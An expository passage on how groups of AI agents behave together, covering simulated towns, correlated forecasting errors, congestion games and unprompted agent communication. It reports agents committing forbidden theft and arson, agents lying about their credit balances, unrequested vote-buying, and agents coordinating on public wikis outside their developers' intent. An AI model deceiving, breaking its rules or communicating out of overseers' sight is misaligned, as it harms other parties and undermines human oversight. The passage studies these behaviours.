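An agent's context also includes the other agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns run by the company Emergence AI. Each town started with ten agents, and the simulation lasted 15 days. The agents needed energy to survive and had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving around, talking, voting, transferring credits, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Their instructions prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

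The crime figures below for the Gemini town come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and those for the other towns come from Desmarais's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. The last column is the average number of credits each agent gave to other agents per day, which the researchers calculated only for towns with survivors.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Credits given |
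|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | – |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 4.44 |

The Grok agents were all dead within four days. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town, but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Agents running the same model also behaved differently within one town. In Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 crimes, while a third committed three. The breakdown adds up to 237 crimes, fewer than the 352 in the news report.

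Good behaviour in one respect didn't guarantee good behaviour in another. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none, although the ledger showed that it had some. Agents also tried to buy votes, a form of bargaining nobody had asked for. The Grok town alone produced about 25 explicit offers, but the records of all five towns confirm only two completed deals, and in one of those the recipient returned the payment.

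#### Can a rehearsal reveal the outcome?

Hidden context is arguably just missing information, since anyone who has the prompts and the models can run the situation in advance and see what happens. Results from Akkil and colleagues support this view. When they ran each town several times, the numbers varied but the broad outcome stayed the same. The towns had also clearly diverged within the first week, so early signs might allow a forecast, although a week would have been too late for the Grok town.

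However, the detailed results come from one run per town. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the simulation with only Grok agents and found large differences between runs with identical rules. A rehearsal also needs every agent's prompt, but in a deal between two companies, neither side has the other's, and the A2A standard deliberately keeps prompts private. A buyer that shared its agent's prompt for a joint rehearsal might reveal the highest price it would pay.

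### Mistakes that don't average out

Asking several forecasters helps when their errors are independent, because some guess too high and others too low. It helps much less when they all err in the same direction. If each pair of n equally accurate forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, the group is worth as much as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between agents that used the same model. Ten such agents are worth 10/7.1, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their prediction market gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

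Anthropic found similar conformity in behaviour. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which is a program for drawing realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although they could talk to each other, agents with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

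Conformity does the most harm when agents compete for something scarce. The flooded job queue described earlier accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Each agent had a reason to ask more often if the others did.

#### Nine agents and two servers

Ezaki and colleagues measured precisely how much conformity reduced a group's performance. In the last round of their task, nine agents each had one unfinished job. One server had recovered and could handle six jobs, and the other could handle two, so the group could complete eight of the nine. Every agent saw a record showing that the recovered server was working again.

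In every group, all nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose the recovered server, so each group completed six jobs and left the other server idle. The Claude Haiku 5.5 agents did the same. If each agent had chosen independently, with a 74% chance of picking the recovered server, each group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

The researchers then added a random number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. The nine Sol agents completed an average of 7.25 jobs when they received different numbers, but only 5.12 when they all received the same number. The recovered server's share of requests was almost identical in the two cases, at 158 and 160 out of 216, so the improvement came from the agents no longer making the same choice at the same time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved to 7.25, but Haiku kept choosing the recovered server regardless of the numbers.

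#### Are smarter agents worse at sharing?

Mori and Johnson also tested groups of four agents sharing two units of capacity. The system overloaded in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. An overload occurs when three or four agents make a request, which would happen 31.25% of the time if each agent decided by coin toss. They suggest that more capable models reason alike and therefore make requests in the same round more often.

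But a self-interested agent in this game can do better than tossing a coin. In the one-round equilibrium where all four agents behave alike, each has about a 65% chance of making a request, and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it about that often, so shared reasoning isn't needed to explain their result. The larger models overloaded it more often than the equilibrium predicts, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in personalities and in how the agents randomised. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the larger ones.

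#### Does mixing models help?

Using different models instead of copies of one model does not fully remove shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This measure exaggerates how alike the models reason, because two forecasters that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measured how often models gave the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, two models did so 60% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

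Variety can also make overloads more frequent. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that used very small language models and competed for one to six places. Using different models and letting the agents adapt increased overloads when there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, but almost eliminated overloads when places were plentiful. The simplest group did best when places were scarce, but only because the researchers had set each agent to request access at random with exactly the right probability. The experiment therefore supports using well-chosen randomness rather than identical models.

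### Agents without reputations or courts

Sharing was stable in the example of daily datasets because each agent remembered the other and could punish it. An agent that changed its name would escape punishment, as in the earlier example of the lying seller. Anthropic argues that agents lack the institutions that solve this problem for people, with "no court to appeal to" and no colleague who remembers them. Punishment may not work even where it exists. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues added sanctions to their simulated town, using a protocol that two of them had designed, the sanctioned agents did not change their behavior.

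Lacking a reputation could make agents more predictable, however. If two agents will never meet again, their Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both withhold. The many equilibria of the folk theorem arise only when agents meet again and remember earlier rounds. So the claim that agents lack reputations partly undercuts the claim that they have many stable patterns to choose from. Both can be true of a market only if just some of its agents have lasting relationships. Anthropic's pricing agents, for example, had no reputation from earlier games, but they met for many rounds within one game. An outsider who can't tell which agents will meet again still can't rule out any of the possible outcomes.

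The player that persists across deals might also be the model rather than the agent. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) considers a few language models that each act for many clients. Two clients may deal with each other only once, but their models interact constantly, and each can learn how often the others cooperate. The paper proves a folk theorem for this case, so patient models could sustain many different outcomes, including ones enforced by punishing a model that deviates. Models would then have reputations, but the outcome would be harder to predict. Each model would also have to follow a consistent policy across its clients, based on information from all their deals. An ordinary agent sees only its own client's deals, so a developer would have to supply that information.

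### What agents have exchanged without being asked

In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. The agents were working on timed tasks, typically a series of five questions that involved looking up facts online. Without being prompted to, they asked each other for answers, pooled their results and posted useful links. Their developers had not intended them to communicate this way.

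Other researchers soon found more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents exchanged more than 100 messages about one task on Iowa cancer statistics and left links for each other on a high school chemistry wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports at least 14 sites, but notes that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

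A case from the following month turned out differently. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced more than 2,600 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud to collect data from a Chinese map service. Many agents worked in parallel on similar questions, but they found no evidence that the agents coordinated in real time. They attribute the similar behaviour to shared goals and, presumably, a shared design. When they asked one agent whether it was communicating with others, it described its task instead of answering.

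Both groups of investigators worked from traces the agents left in public. They couldn't see the agents' full instructions or private reasoning, so they can't tell whether the difference came from the models, the prompts or the lack of a convenient place to post. They would also have missed any coordination on Tencent's cloud that left no public trace.

#### Pooling is not bargaining

The agents on the wiki exchanged information, but the reported activity looks like pooling rather than bargaining. Agents that pool information post it for anyone to use, while a bargaining agent makes its help conditional, as in "I will give you this answer if you give me that one".

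The agents had little reason to bargain because sharing answers cost them little. Suppose an answer is worth 10 credits to any agent that needs it, and posting it costs 0.1 credits. If nobody grades the agents against each other, the agent that posts the answer loses almost nothing when others use it. Its reservation value is close to zero, so there is hardly any price to negotiate. If only the best-scoring agent won a prize, an agent could lose the prize by sharing an answer, so it would have a reason to ask for something in return.

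Pooling still needs explanation, because an agent could save the 0.1 credits by reading the board without posting. The agents may have expected others to post in return, or they may have treated the group's success as their goal. Either way, the wiki shows that agents can find each other and exchange information without instructions. The offers to buy votes in the simulated towns are better evidence of unprompted bargaining, because each side's help depended on the other's.

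### Are identical agents easier to predict than people?

The conformity that makes groups of agents fragile should also make them easier to study. A company can test an agent before a negotiation by running the same model on the same prompt a thousand times, which it can't do with a human negotiator.

Suppose 100 buyers choose between two sellers, and each buyer is equally likely to pick either one. If the buyers choose independently, the first seller will almost always get between 40 and 60 customers. If the buyers are copies of the same AI model that all make the same choice, the first seller will get either none or all 100, so the total is harder to predict for most observers. But someone who has the model and its input can run another copy to see what the buyers will choose, which makes identical agents easier for that person to predict than people.

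Predictions of averages can be very good under these conditions. Ezaki and colleagues used 11 groups to estimate how often agents made each choice, then predicted how many jobs a twelfth group would complete. The agents' choices never varied in 38 of the 72 conditions. In the other 34, the predicted averages were off by only 0.056 jobs on average. Such forecasts may not stay accurate, though. When the researchers repeated one condition at different times, the share of Luna agents that chose the recovered server ranged from 27% to 52%.

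The outcome of a single deal is much harder to predict. In Project Deal, the stronger model had an advantage, but it probably got a seller the better price for only about two items in three. Rehearsing the negotiation could give a better prediction, but it would require both sides' models, prompts and previous messages, and the result could still vary from run to run.

Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to predict the loss across a whole market, without access to the prompts. If all the agents rush to one server, the loss is the number of jobs that both servers could finish minus the number that one could finish alone. With nine jobs and one round left, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with nine jobs and a second round, it is zero. The loss with Claude Haiku 5.5 matched the prediction exactly in all four settings that Ezaki and colleagues tested.

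The calculation works only if the forecaster knows which server the agents will prefer. Four of the five models crowded into the recovered server, but Gemini sent most of its requests to the smaller one. In the simulated towns, runs with the same mix of models had broadly the same outcome, but the Grok agents' crime rate fell tenfold when the mix changed. A forecast for one market may therefore be wrong once different agents join it.
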